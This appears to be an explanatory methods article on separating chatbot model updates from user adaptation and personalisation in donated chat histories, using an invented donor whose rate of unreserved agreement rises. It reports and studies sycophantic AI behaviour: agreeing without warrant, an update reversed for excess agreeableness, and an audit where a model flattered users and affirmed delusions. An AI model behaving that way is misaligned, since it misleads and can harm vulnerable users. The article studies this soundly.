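# Separating model updates from user adaptation in personal chat histories

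## What a personal chat history shows and why its trends have several causes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep a record of what each user typed and what the system replied. Most users can download that record, and a person who has used one chatbot for a year may notice that the later replies differ from the early ones, for example by being longer, warmer or quicker to agree. The record is good evidence that the replies changed but much poorer evidence of why. Over the same months, the company may have replaced the model or rewritten its standing instructions, the chatbot may have started using stored facts about the user, and the user may have begun asking for different things.

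### Obtaining and donating a history

OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that users can request an export through the account settings or the company's privacy portal. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for a settings export then works for 24 hours. The ZIP file contains the conversations in JSON, a structured text format. Users with free or paid personal accounts can export their own data, but members of a Business or Enterprise workspace cannot. An export cannot restore chats that the user has already deleted, so the record may have undetectable gaps.

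Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) built its InVivoGPT dataset from chat histories that 300 people obtained under this right. Each history contains both sides of every exchange, the time of each message and a model label. This label is the model name stored with a message, and it may not identify the exact version.

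A donor is someone who exports their chat history and gives it to researchers. The amount of text researchers receive varies a good deal. Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, describes Port, a web application that runs entirely in the participant's browser. It extracts the conversations, shows them in a searchable table, and sends nothing until the participant has had a chance to review them and agrees. Fifteen humanities students donated this way in a Utrecht University study. Their chats might have exposed cheating, so the university signed an assurance that nobody would force the researchers to hand over the chats.

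For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a tool that labelled each message by type, and donors shared only a file of these labels, with no conversation text. This protects donors, but researchers studying change have no text to score again if they come to doubt the labels. Donating full text has a different drawback. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) learned from the consent form that the researchers could not delete a history on request later, because they kept no link between person and file. Some teams never meet the donors. The histories in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) came from Measure Protocol, a data company that pays people who opt in.

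Studies of donated chat histories can be large. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria uploaded 202,590 conversations. But donors are not a random sample of users. Cheng and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Of the 932 people who started it, 139 were eligible and 52 finished. Among users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who had started using the chatbot earlier and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate their chats. A trend among donors may therefore not hold for newer or more guarded users.

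Asking people to recall their use would be easier, but it misses a lot. Only 12 of the 52 donors to Cheng and colleagues correctly named the kind of personal request they made most often. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), compared survey answers from 24 donors with 24 donated logs. Paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the logs. This gap is very large, but it is a difference between groups, because Voncken did not link each person's answers to their log.

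### Turns, conversations and system prompts

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A conversation is a set of turns in the same thread. The provider usually also places a system prompt, which the user never sees, before the user's messages. It contains instructions about things like tone or when to search the web.

These instructions can change behaviour while the model stays the same. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to OpenAI's o4-mini. It searched the web on 634 of them with the search instructions from its own system prompt, which outsiders had reverse-engineered, and on 478 with the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 prompts with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's, so the choice of model still mattered more than the instructions.

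### Five terms for change

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural drift | Any change over time in how the chatbot replies in a history, whatever its cause | Questions about dinner drew one recipe in January and a choice of five in June |
| Model behaviour shift | A change in the replies the system would give to the same input with the same settings and context | "Should I text my ex?", typed into a fresh chat with memory off, mostly drew a no in spring and mostly a yes in autumn |
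| Model update | A provider-side change to the weights (the learned numbers that fix how a model responds), the system prompt or the routing between models, announced or not | The company adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers |
| User adaptation | Change in one person's prompts, topics, reliance or trust over time | Someone who began with spreadsheet formulas now asks whether to leave her job |
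| Personalisation | Change in replies that comes from stored memories, past chats, custom instructions or chosen tone settings | The chatbot leaves meat out of a menu because a stored note records that the user is vegetarian |

A model update is a change the company makes to the chatbot's model. It may or may not cause a model behaviour shift, which is a change in how often the chatbot gives each kind of reply. For example, a new model may write better code but agree with people as often as the old one did. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two tries, two different replies are not enough to establish a shift.

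Personalisation is hard to separate from the user's own behaviour. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes ChatGPT's bio tool, which stores, updates and deletes memory entries for use in later conversations. The entries draw on what the user has typed, so a person who starts confiding more also gives the tool more information to store.

People change how they use chatbots over time. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that donors sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and separated personal questions that ask for a verdict ("was my manager unfair?") from those that ask for help in thinking. Measured in three-month blocks, the share asking for a verdict rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80. Requests for the chatbot to make a decision also grew, while requests for a set of options shrank.

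### The invented donor

The behaviour in the running example is sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly as agreeing with users even when nothing warrants it. Researchers have measured it in quite different ways, including whether a model agrees with false claims, takes the user's side in a quarrel, or fails to question how the user framed a problem.

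The donor and her numbers are invented. Over twelve months, she states an opinion or a plan 600 times, 300 in each half. Each of these messages is a scored opportunity, meaning a user message that the chatbot could respond to with the behaviour under study. The chatbot agrees without reservation 120 times in the first half (40%) and 165 times in the second (55%). The provider replaced the model at the midpoint, and memory was turned on in month nine.

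Unreserved agreement is a wider category than sycophancy. Some of her plans are good, and then a plain yes is the right answer.

### What could have produced the 15-point rise

The half-year averages can't show whether the new model caused the rise in agreement, even though it arrived exactly between the two halves. They would look the same if agreement had risen slightly every month and the replacement had had no effect. The provider may also have changed the system prompt or the routing on some other date without announcing it.

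Memory can explain only replies from month nine onwards. If her messages are spread evenly across the year, about 200 of those in the second half come in months nine to twelve. For memory to explain the whole rise, the chatbot would have to agree with 62.5% of those 200 messages while its agreement rate in months seven and eight stayed at 40%.

The donor could have caused the rise herself. Suppose that all year the chatbot agrees with 30% of her plans about work and 60% of her plans about her private life. If private plans go from 100 of the 300 in the first half to 250 of the 300 in the second, overall agreement rises from 40% to 55%, though the chatbot treats each kind of plan as before. Topics shift in real histories too, and the shift can coincide with a change of model. Karnam and colleagues found that health's share of conversations was 33% larger under GPT-4o than under the older GPT-3.5,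 while programming's share was 52% smaller. Agreement could also have risen without a change in topics if she had begun to phrase her plans more firmly, ask for support outright, or make better plans.

Scoring errors can also create an apparent rise if they differ between the two halves of the history. Analysts often use a judge model, a language model that labels the messages. Suppose the true rate of plain agreement stayed at 40%, so that 180 of the second-half replies contain some reservation. If the judge mislabels a quarter of those as plain agreement, the count rises by 45 and the measured rate is 55%. An error of this size is plausible, since Karnam and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human ones and found accuracy of 70% to 83%, depending on the task. Errors may differ between the halves because someone swapped the judge or reworded its instructions between batches, or because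 the new model hedges in phrases that the judge misses.

Deletion could also have produced the gap, if she had deleted second-half chats in which the chatbot argued with her. Chance is less likely to explain the whole gap. If the 300 replies in each half were independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap would be about 7 to 23 points. But replies within one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the real interval is probably wider.

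Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one cause can lead to another. Cheng and colleagues also analysed prompts from 1,015 people in a longitudinal study of sycophantic chatbots, and concluded that models biased towards a particular perspective lead users to ask for more verdicts. A more agreeable model might therefore lead the invented donor to seek approval. Her history would then show user adaptation that began with a model update.

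The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the new model agrees more often with the same messages, the provider should fix it by retraining the model or rewriting the system prompt. If the donor has come to ask for approval more often, it makes more sense to warn her. After seeing an analysis of their own histories, 19 of the 52 donors to Cheng and colleagues said they intended to rely less on chatbots for verdicts, though this doesn't show that they did. If memory is responsible, its designers could limit what it stores or keep it from being used when someone asks for advice. If the trend comes from the judge's errors, the chatbot doesn't need fixing.

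Warning the user is also the weaker remedy if the model is at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The researchers take this as a sign that user-side measures are unlikely to be enough.

### Donated histories and controlled trials

A controlled trial removes much of this ambiguity because the researchers decide which chatbot each person uses. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of those three chatbot styles or to no chatbot, which made the groups alike on average at the start. Every chatbot ran on the same dated version of GPT-4o, so the model did not change during the study, and the researchers reset the chat history after each conversation so that no memory built up. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less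 satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and the researchers could trace this difference to the chatbot's style.

The same trial shows that users can change even when the provider changes nothing about the system. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot and those with the neutral one both reported feeling more understood as the weeks went by.

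That control makes the study less realistic. Participants held twelve scheduled sessions on topics from a list of 16, which the researchers had written around choices of questionable wisdom, and 15.7% of those with a chatbot did not complete all twelve. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of studying long-term use and finds the same trade-off throughout. Trials isolate causes, but they typically last weeks, and people may behave differently when they know that someone is logging them. Field data capture natural behaviour but mix the effects of outside events with everything else. Donated histories have the advantage that most of the messages predate any request from a researcher, so donors wrote them for their own purposes, sometimes over several years.

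Unlike trial data, a personal chat history does not come from conditions that researchers assigned. The invented donor got the new model for all her messages at once, memory was turned on after that, and she chose what to ask next based on earlier replies. Her history therefore contains no replies from the old model with memory on, a condition to which a trial could have assigned people.

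## What is being estimated, and why one history cannot separate two steady trends

The question "How much did the new model raise agreement?" has more than one correct answer for the invented donor, because she may have started writing differently in response to the new model. Before calculating anything, the analyst has to decide whether her reaction counts as part of the update's effect.

### The model's own effect, its total effect and the effect of personalisation

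The fixed-input effect of an update is how much it shifts the model's behaviour, averaged over a chosen set of messages. The total effect also counts the user's reaction. It is the difference between the replies she gets after the update and those she would have got over the same months if the old model had stayed and she had written her messages in response to it. The personalisation effect is how much personalisation changes the replies when the model and the messages stay the same.

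Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured both the fixed-input and the total effect for image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or to versions of the newer DALL-E 3, and each person wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce a target picture. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, and this alone produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from better prompts. Because the models were assigned at random, the model must have caused the difference in prompting.

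In one group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which reduced the gain by 58%. So "the same input" has to mean the same typed message, with any hidden rewriting treated as part of the provider's system.

The 49% comes from a 25-minute task with a cash bonus, and people who chat for their own purposes may adapt much less. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024 and found that the complexity of a user's messages grew by only 6% to 10% over their time using it.

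For the invented donor, suppose that some of her messages state a plan and others ask the chatbot to back it.

| Type of message | Old model agrees | New model agrees | Share of first half | Share of second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | 35% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Asks for backing | 60% | 65% | 20% | 60% |

These numbers give 40% agreement in the first half and 55% in the second, as in her history. If the new model had answered her first-half messages, it would have agreed with 45% of them, so the fixed-input effect is 5 points. If the update caused the whole change in her phrasing, its total effect is 15 points, 10 of which come from her reaction. In this example, the new model adds 5 points to both types of message. If it added more to one type, the fixed-input effect would depend on whether the analyst used her first-half or second-half messages.

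Memory complicates these definitions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* notes that ChatGPT itself selects what to store. A new model may therefore store different things about the same person, and part of an update's total effect may come through memory. A fixed-input comparison should use the same stored entries for both models.

### Why adjusting for later prompts misleads

In the example, matching plain statements with plain statements and requests for backing with requests for backing across the two halves gives an estimate of 5 points. This understates the total effect because it leaves out the 10 points that the update caused by changing how she writes. The method in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) requires that the treatment not affect any variable the analyst adjusts for. Prompts written after an update fail that condition if the update influenced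 them.

Adjustment can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose that each half of the year has 150 sound plans and 150 shaky ones, and that both models agree with 60% of the donor's sound plans and 20% of her shaky ones, however she phrases them. Agreement is then 40% in both halves. In the first half, she asks for backing only when a plan is shaky. The new model is warmer but no more agreeable, and its warmth leads her to ask for backing on 100 of her sound plans too. Agreement rises from 20% to 36% among requests for backing and stays at 60% among plain statements. If the analyst weights the two types equally, as in the first half, the result is an 8-point rise, though the true effect is zero on either definition.

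The error arises because the label "asks for backing" covers different plans before and after the update. The chatbot responds to the whole message, but the analyst adjusted only for the label. Adjusting for the soundness of the plan too would remove the error here, but a real history will have other differences that nobody labeled. Replay avoids the problem by holding the entire message fixed.

Not adjusting for the prompts can also bias the estimate. If the donor began asking for backing because of a crisis at work, the unadjusted 15 points include a change that had nothing to do with the update.

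### Two slopes in one history

Even an analyst who settles for a total effect still has to separate it from changes that the user would have made anyway. A simple model of the replies is:

reply measure = donor constant + f(date) + g(tenure)

The donor constant is the typical level of that person's chats. The function f is meant to capture what the provider changed over calendar time, and g what the user changed as she gained experience. But f also picks up the effects of exam seasons and news, which follow the calendar, and g picks up the effects of stored memories, which build up with tenure.

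Suppose that the donor's agreement rate had climbed in a straight line, from 40% on her first day to 55% a year later, instead of differing between two halves. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Yearly change from provider and user | First day | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider +15, user 0 | 40% | 40 + 7.5 + 0 = 47.5% | 40 + 15 + 0 = 55% |
| Provider +25, user −10 | 40% | 40 + 12.5 − 5 = 47.5% | 40 + 25 − 10 = 55% |
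| Provider 0, user +15 | 40% | 40 + 0 + 7.5 = 47.5% | 40 + 0 + 15 = 55% |

In the second explanation, the provider made the chatbot much more agreeable while the donor learned to ask for criticism. All three explanations also give the same figure on all the other days. The date always equals her fixed start date plus her tenure, so each passing day adds one day to both the date and her tenure. Her history can show only that the two slopes add up to 15.

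Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review over a century of attempts to separate the effects of age, date of measurement (period) and date of birth (cohort), when age always equals period minus cohort. They point out that following a single cohort over time gives only the sum of the age and period slopes. The same is true of one donor's chat history, where tenure takes the place of age and the start date takes the place of the birth date.

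Collecting more messages doesn't solve this problem. In *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, Fosse and Winship (2019) stress that it would remain even in an infinite sample. With 60,000 scored opportunities from one donor, we could estimate the 15 very precisely but still couldn't divide it.

### Why pooling donors does not fix the slopes

Including donors who started at different times does not separate the two trends if the analyst gives each donor a separate constant. On any one date some donors are new and others experienced, but the constants absorb the effect of their different start dates. Analysts usually include these constants because people differ in how they write and what they ask about.

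The proof is short. Write t for the date, e for a donor's start date and t − e for tenure. A donor with constant a has the reply measure

a + f(t) + g(t − e).

Now choose any number k. Add kt to the date function, and subtract k(t − e) from the tenure function. The sum changes by

kt − k(t − e) = ke.

The quantity ke is fixed for each donor because e never changes. Replacing the constant a with a − ke cancels it, so the predictions stay the same for every donor on every date. Since k can be any number, a provider slope of 15 fits the data exactly as well as one of 25 or −40.

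Two donors start a year apart, and time is measured in years from the first one's start. In one version, both have a constant of 40, the provider adds 15 points a year, and tenure adds nothing, so both are at 55% after one year and 70% after two. In a second version, with k = 10, the provider adds 25 points a year, tenure subtracts 10, and the later starter's constant falls to 30. The first donor is then at 40 + 25 − 10 = 55% after one year and 40 + 50 − 20 = 70% after two, and the later one is at 30 + 25 = 55% and 30 + 50 − 10 = 70%. The second version gives the same percentages by assuming only that the later starter draws less agreement to begin with.

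The same algebra appears throughout the age-period-cohort literature. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that age minus period plus cohort is always zero when each is measured from its midpoint, so an analyst can add any multiple of this sum to a model without changing its predictions. Borusyak and colleagues prove the equivalent result for studies in which everyone eventually receives a treatment. They also warn that statistical software, given an indicator for every person, date and time since treatment, may drop one without notice and return a curve with an arbitrary slope. An analyst who fits donor, month and tenure indicators could therefore publish a steady "learning effect" that came from whichever month the software dropped.

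In *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, Okubo (2026) proves the result for repeated surveys, where being interviewed may change how people answer later. His model has a constant for each group of people who joined the survey at the same time, rather than for each person, and the slope still cannot be recovered.

### Jumps and bends that the data can still show

Adding kt tilts the date function f but cannot create or remove a jump in it. Suppose f rises by 8 points in the month of an update and by 1 point in an ordinary month. Setting k to 12 points a year adds 1 point to each month's rise, so these become 9 and 2, and the difference is still 7. Changes in slope are also preserved. If the provider's slope drops from 10 points a year to 4, adding k to both slopes leaves the drop at 6.

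Subtracting one donor's monthly change from another's reveals these differences in pooled histories. Suppose two donors both reach their fourth month of use, one in March and the other in June. The first donor's change from the previous month is the date function's step into March plus the tenure function's step into month four. The second donor's change is the date function's step into June plus the same tenure step. Subtracting the first change from the second leaves only the difference between the two date steps. The data therefore show how much faster agreement rose in June than in March for reasons tied to the date, but not how fast it rose in either month.

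This subtraction needs at least two start dates. In the invented donor's history, a jump on the day of the update is also a jump at exactly six months of use. Attributing that jump to the provider assumes that people's habits change gradually, which is often reasonable over a few days but much less so over months.

Okubo shows that regularly spaced start dates cause a further loss. Suppose every donor is a student who started in September, though not all in the same year. Tenure then determines the calendar month, so a dip in agreement each May could come from exam season or from something that recurs in the ninth month of each year of use. Wide time bands can cause a similar problem. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) shows that bends become ambiguous when age is recorded in five-year groups and period in single years.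 Recording dates by month but tenure only by year would risk the same ambiguity.

All of this assumes that the effects of date and tenure add together. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that assuming separate, additive effects is a conceptual error, and a worse one than the identification problem. The objection has some force here, because a new model might agree more readily with experienced users because their prompts are more detailed, and then no single jump would describe the update's effect. Allowing for such interactions makes the statistical model more realistic, but Fosse and Winship note that each added interaction leaves one more quantity undetermined.

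Because the sum of the slopes is known, limits on one slope also limit the other. If the sum is 15 points a year and the analyst can defend a tenure slope between 0 and 5, the provider's slope must lie between 10 and 15. Fosse and Winship also derive limits from the shape of a curve. Suppose the analyst is confident that agreement never falls with tenure, but the tenure curve's departures from a straight line, which the data can identify, include a stretch that falls at 2 points a year. The tenure slope must then be at least 2 to offset that fall, so the provider's slope can be at most 13.

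### Assumptions that could break the tie

To estimate a single value for each slope, the analyst needs an assumption strong enough to fix k. One possible assumption is that the provider changed nothing between two known dates. The date function is then flat over that stretch, so any trend within it must come from tenure. With pooled donors, one flat stretch determines the slopes for the whole period, because k is the same throughout. With a single history, the analyst must also assume that the user kept changing at the same pace after the stretch ended.

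A small error in this assumption can cause a large error in the estimated slope, especially over a short stretch. If the analyst treats two neighbouring months as identical when an unannounced change raised agreement by half a point, the estimated slope is wrong by 6 points a year. Over six months, the same half-point error makes the slope wrong by only 1 point a year, so long stretches are much safer. A long stretch also allows a partial check, because jumps and bends within it would show that the provider changed something. This check would not detect a slow, steady change.

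The tie can also break when donors use different models on the same date. Comparing these donors shows how the models differ without knowing the slopes. The 300 donors to Karnam and colleagues included 91 ChatGPT Plus subscribers and 209 free users, so this comparison would be available whenever the two plans ran different models. It separates the steady trends only if the model label accounts for everything the provider changed, in which case the analyst can drop the date function.

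Fosse and Winship call this strategy the use of proxy variables. In one of their examples, a researcher studying women's employment replaced the calendar year with the unemployment rate. They suggest testing whether the date's effect still bends once the proxy is in the model. In chat histories, any remaining bends would point to changes that the label misses. The strategy fails if the proxy rises in a straight line with time, as a version number might if the provider released updates at regular intervals.

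People also choose which model they use. Someone may start paying for a stronger model in the same month that she starts asking about her divorce. Her donor constant accounts for her permanent traits but not for a change in her needs, so the estimated difference between the two models would include the effect of the change in subject.

Assuming that people who started at different times are alike on average would also fix k. In the earlier example with two donors, k = 10 required the later starter to have a constant 10 points lower, and this assumption rules out such a difference on average between earlier and later starters. Comparing newcomers and experienced users on the same date then gives the effect of tenure directly.

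This is probably the least believable of the four. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who joined Bing Copilot later behaved differently from those who joined earlier, and that their arrival caused most of the change in the user population. Population-wide changes were about three times as large as the changes within individual users. Their measures mostly describe what people typed, and agreement might differ less between the two groups. But the chatbot responds to what people type, so an analyst should expect some difference in replies too.

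Researchers can also make the assumption without stating it. Multilevel models, which pull each group's estimate towards a common average, return a full set of slopes from age-period-cohort data. Fosse and Winship show that these models usually do so by setting the cohort slope close to zero. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* likewise reports bias from Bayesian regularisation, a related way of shrinking estimates.

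Okubo considers the weaker assumption that groups differ by start date only up to some limit, which is easier to defend. If starting a year later shifts a donor's typical agreement by at most 3 points, a provider slope estimated at 15 under the assumption of no difference could be anywhere from 12 to 18.

If use is uneven, counting experience in conversations instead of days breaks the identity. When a donor stops chatting for two months, the date advances but her count does not, so any change across the gap comes from the provider. Okubo finds the same advantage in the US Current Population Survey, which interviews households for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews them for four more. That schedule can separate a steady effect per interview from a steady effect per month, which equally spaced interviews cannot do. The invented donor sends 50 scored messages every month, so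 her count rises in step with the calendar and cannot separate the two trends.

A pause in her history would not help much either. At 15 points a year, the provider's changes during a two-month pause would amount to 2.5 points. Even if all replies were independent, she would need about 3,200 scored opportunities on each side of the pause to measure a change to within 2.5 points, and she has 600 in all.

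Differences in how heavily people use the chatbot are more informative. Suppose agreement rises by 15 points a year for a donor who has 600 conversations a year and by 11 points for one who has 120. If each conversation has the same effect on both, the 480 extra conversations account for the 4-point difference. The heavy user's own adaptation then comes to 5 points a year, the light user's to 1, and the provider's share is 10 for both. The assumption of equal effects is the weak point. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users differed from light ones from early on, so each conversation may well affect them differently too. The update may also change the number of conversations, if a more agreeable model leads people to chat more. Adjusting for that number would then repeat the mistake of adjusting for later prompts.

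Some analysts avoid the algebra by measuring the user directly. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as speaking in the first person or expressing feelings, rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% by the end of their data. Users treated the chatbot as human-like in a steady 20% to 30% of turns, so the researchers concluded that the model had changed, not the users. Their conclusion amounts to setting the user slope to zero because one measure of user behaviour was flat.

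The average share of a participant's turns that treated ChatGPT as a companion did rise over those months, from 5.7% to 9.1%, and companion turns drew more human-like replies. But even if every extra companion turn changed an ordinary reply into a human-like one, this would account for only about 3.4 of the 30 points. A change in topics is also an unlikely explanation, because the rate was similar across topics. The researchers' conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends on users not having changed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Their measure counted only cues such as "you", "please", slang and greetings.

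## Reconstructing what the provider changed, and when

An analyst who finds a jump in agreement needs to know whether the provider changed anything around that time. Part of the answer is in the export, which records the time and model label of each reply. The rest comes from the provider's release notes and the donor.

### Timestamps and model labels

The analyst starts by listing every reply with its time, conversation and model label, then finds the first and last day each label appears. If one label replaces another overnight, the provider probably switched models. If two labels alternate for weeks, the donor may have been choosing between models, or the system may have selected them automatically.

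Each reply needs its own model label, because one conversation can include replies from several models. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Someone who returned to a GPT-5.1 conversation in April therefore got replies from a newer model. That model also had the GPT-5.1 replies as context, which may have made its style more like theirs.

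A label can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI lists at least eight changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and May 2025, including an update that it reversed within days because the replies were too agreeable. If the export labels replies from all these versions "GPT-4o", only their dates can separate them.

Developers can avoid some of this confusion by using OpenAI's API, which lets programs send prompts to its models. There they can often request a dated version of a model, called a snapshot. They can also request a name such as chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI updates to refer to each new snapshot. A label in a personal history is more like chatgpt-4o-latest than a dated snapshot, because the model it refers to can change while the label stays the same.

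### Release notes as evidence

The analyst then looks for a release note that matches each change of label, and for notes about changes that did not alter the label. This requires more than one log, because the *Model Release Notes* cover updates to GPT-5.5 but not its launch on 23 April 2026, which appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Anthropic and Google also publish dated notes for Claude and Gemini, so the same procedure works for them.

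Some entries in OpenAI's notes appear late. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings, and had reduced it at a third by mistake. An analyst who relied on the notes in late January would have recorded no change. The notes also have no entry for the launch of one version of o4-mini. They mention that version only because OpenAI withdrew it on 6 June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, after its monitoring tools detected more flagged content.

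The descriptions also vary in how much they explain. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it admitted that it could not say exactly how the replies differed. By contrast, in its note of 16 March 2026, it said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "If you want…". An analyst can count such phrases day by day to estimate when the update reached a donor. This works only if the phrases are not part of the behaviour under study, because it would be circular to date an update by the day agreement rose and then conclude that the update had raised agreement.

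Published system prompts can fill some gaps. Anthropic has published dated prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. For other chatbots, the analyst may have to rely on prompts that outsiders extracted, like those Amani and colleagues used. If a copy from 1 May lacks an instruction and a copy from 1 June includes it, the provider added it between those dates.

### Kinds of provider change

| What changed | Dated example from ChatGPT | Would the model label reveal it? |
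|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 October 2025: OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to respond better to distress | Probably not, because the name stayed the same |
| System prompt | 22 January 2026: OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality | Probably not, because the name stayed the same |
| Routing | 18 March 2026: GPT-5.4 mini began answering paying users who had reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Only if the export stores the name of the substitute model |
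| Memory | 3 September 2024: OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be better at saving key parts of a conversation | No |
| Interface | 16 July 2026: OpenAI redesigned the desktop app to make it easier to choose between Chat and Work | No |

A new layout, like the one OpenAI (2026) introduced for all plans in July, may affect only what people type and where they type it. The cut in reasoning time fits none of the table's five categories, but it could change the replies, so it needs its own line in the log.

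One release can combine several kinds of change. Before October 2025, OpenAI had been sending conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. In its 3 October update, it retrained GPT-5 Instant and began sending those conversations to that model instead. A distressed user who had selected a non-reasoning model could therefore have experienced changes in weights and routing at once.

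Releases can also be so close together that a monthly average mixes them. OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026, then made the model's tone "more measured and grounded" on 10 February. It released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and revised it on 16 March. These four changes came in under eight weeks, and the first two may have partly cancelled each other out. An analyst who compared early January with April would see only the combined effect of all four.

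OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. This was a much larger change than any of the others for people who still used that model, but it did not affect people who had already moved to GPT-5.2.

### Plan, country and settings

A release note applies to a donor only if she had access to the product it describes. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, it left out the Free and Go plans. On 7 October, OpenAI began moving paying users to GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users were due to get the smaller GPT-6 Luna from the next day.

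Whether a change reached a user can also depend on their country. OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working between conversations, on 29 September 2026, but not for Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The model behind a chat can also depend on which part of the app the donor used. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the models in ChatGPT's Work mode, meant for longer tasks, were separate from those in Chat. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, came to Work and to the coding tool Codex in October, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) also record. An analyst would therefore be wrong to assign Terra to a donor's ordinary chats from that month.

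The analyst should therefore ask each donor about her plan, country, usual mode and chosen tone, and when any of these changed. Payment receipts can date a change of plan more reliably than memory. Tone settings matter because a donor who had already chosen a tone may have noticed little of the new default personality in January 2026.

### Exact, staged and unknown dates

A date is exact if the provider names the day and the change reached everyone on the donor's plan that day. The retirement of GPT-4o qualifies, since OpenAI announced it two weeks ahead for a single day. The personality prompt of 22 January also has a named day and no mention of a gradual release. Leaving out a few days on either side is still sensible, partly because a change made in the evening in California falls on the next day in Europe. For someone with 50 scored opportunities a month, leaving out a week removes about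 12 of them.

A date is staged if the provider released the change gradually. The announcement gives the earliest day a donor could have received the change, but usually not the latest. For example, OpenAI told users in *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* that Work was reaching eligible accounts "over the coming days" and that some users might not see it yet.

The merger of Chat and Work is a harder case because two people on the same plan could have used different versions of ChatGPT for weeks. OpenAI began the merger on 24 November 2026 with a small group of Pro subscribers and planned to extend shared usage limits to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers in December, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT's Big Change*. Anthropic had already made a similar change in September, when it combined Claude's chat and its work tool Cowork in one app, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mint's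 *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026).

The merger may also have changed how ChatGPT replied. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes early users who found the merged version less personal and too quick to offer options. Before the merger reached his account, the article's author asked "How are you?" in both modes and got a warmer reply, with an emoji, in Chat. A few complaints and one pair of replies are weak evidence of how replies changed in general. The article also says users could get a more chat-like version back by selecting "Latest" from the list of models, so some histories may switch back and forth.

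Usage limits can also change which model replies. NDTV Profit reports that under the merged system, people who use up their shared allowance can continue with the Instant model. A heavy user might therefore get more Instant replies towards the end of each allowance period, even if no model had been updated.

A date is unknown if the analyst cannot place it within a known release window. This grade covers changes the provider disclosed without saying when they happened, as well as changes the provider never disclosed, which the analyst can suspect but not list.

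### The August and October 2025 audit

A test of GPT-5 suggests how much a model could change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI says points to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting with one of 14 opening messages, many of them about conspiracy theories or signs of mania. A judge model marked good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

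In mid-August 2025, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one. In early October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin.

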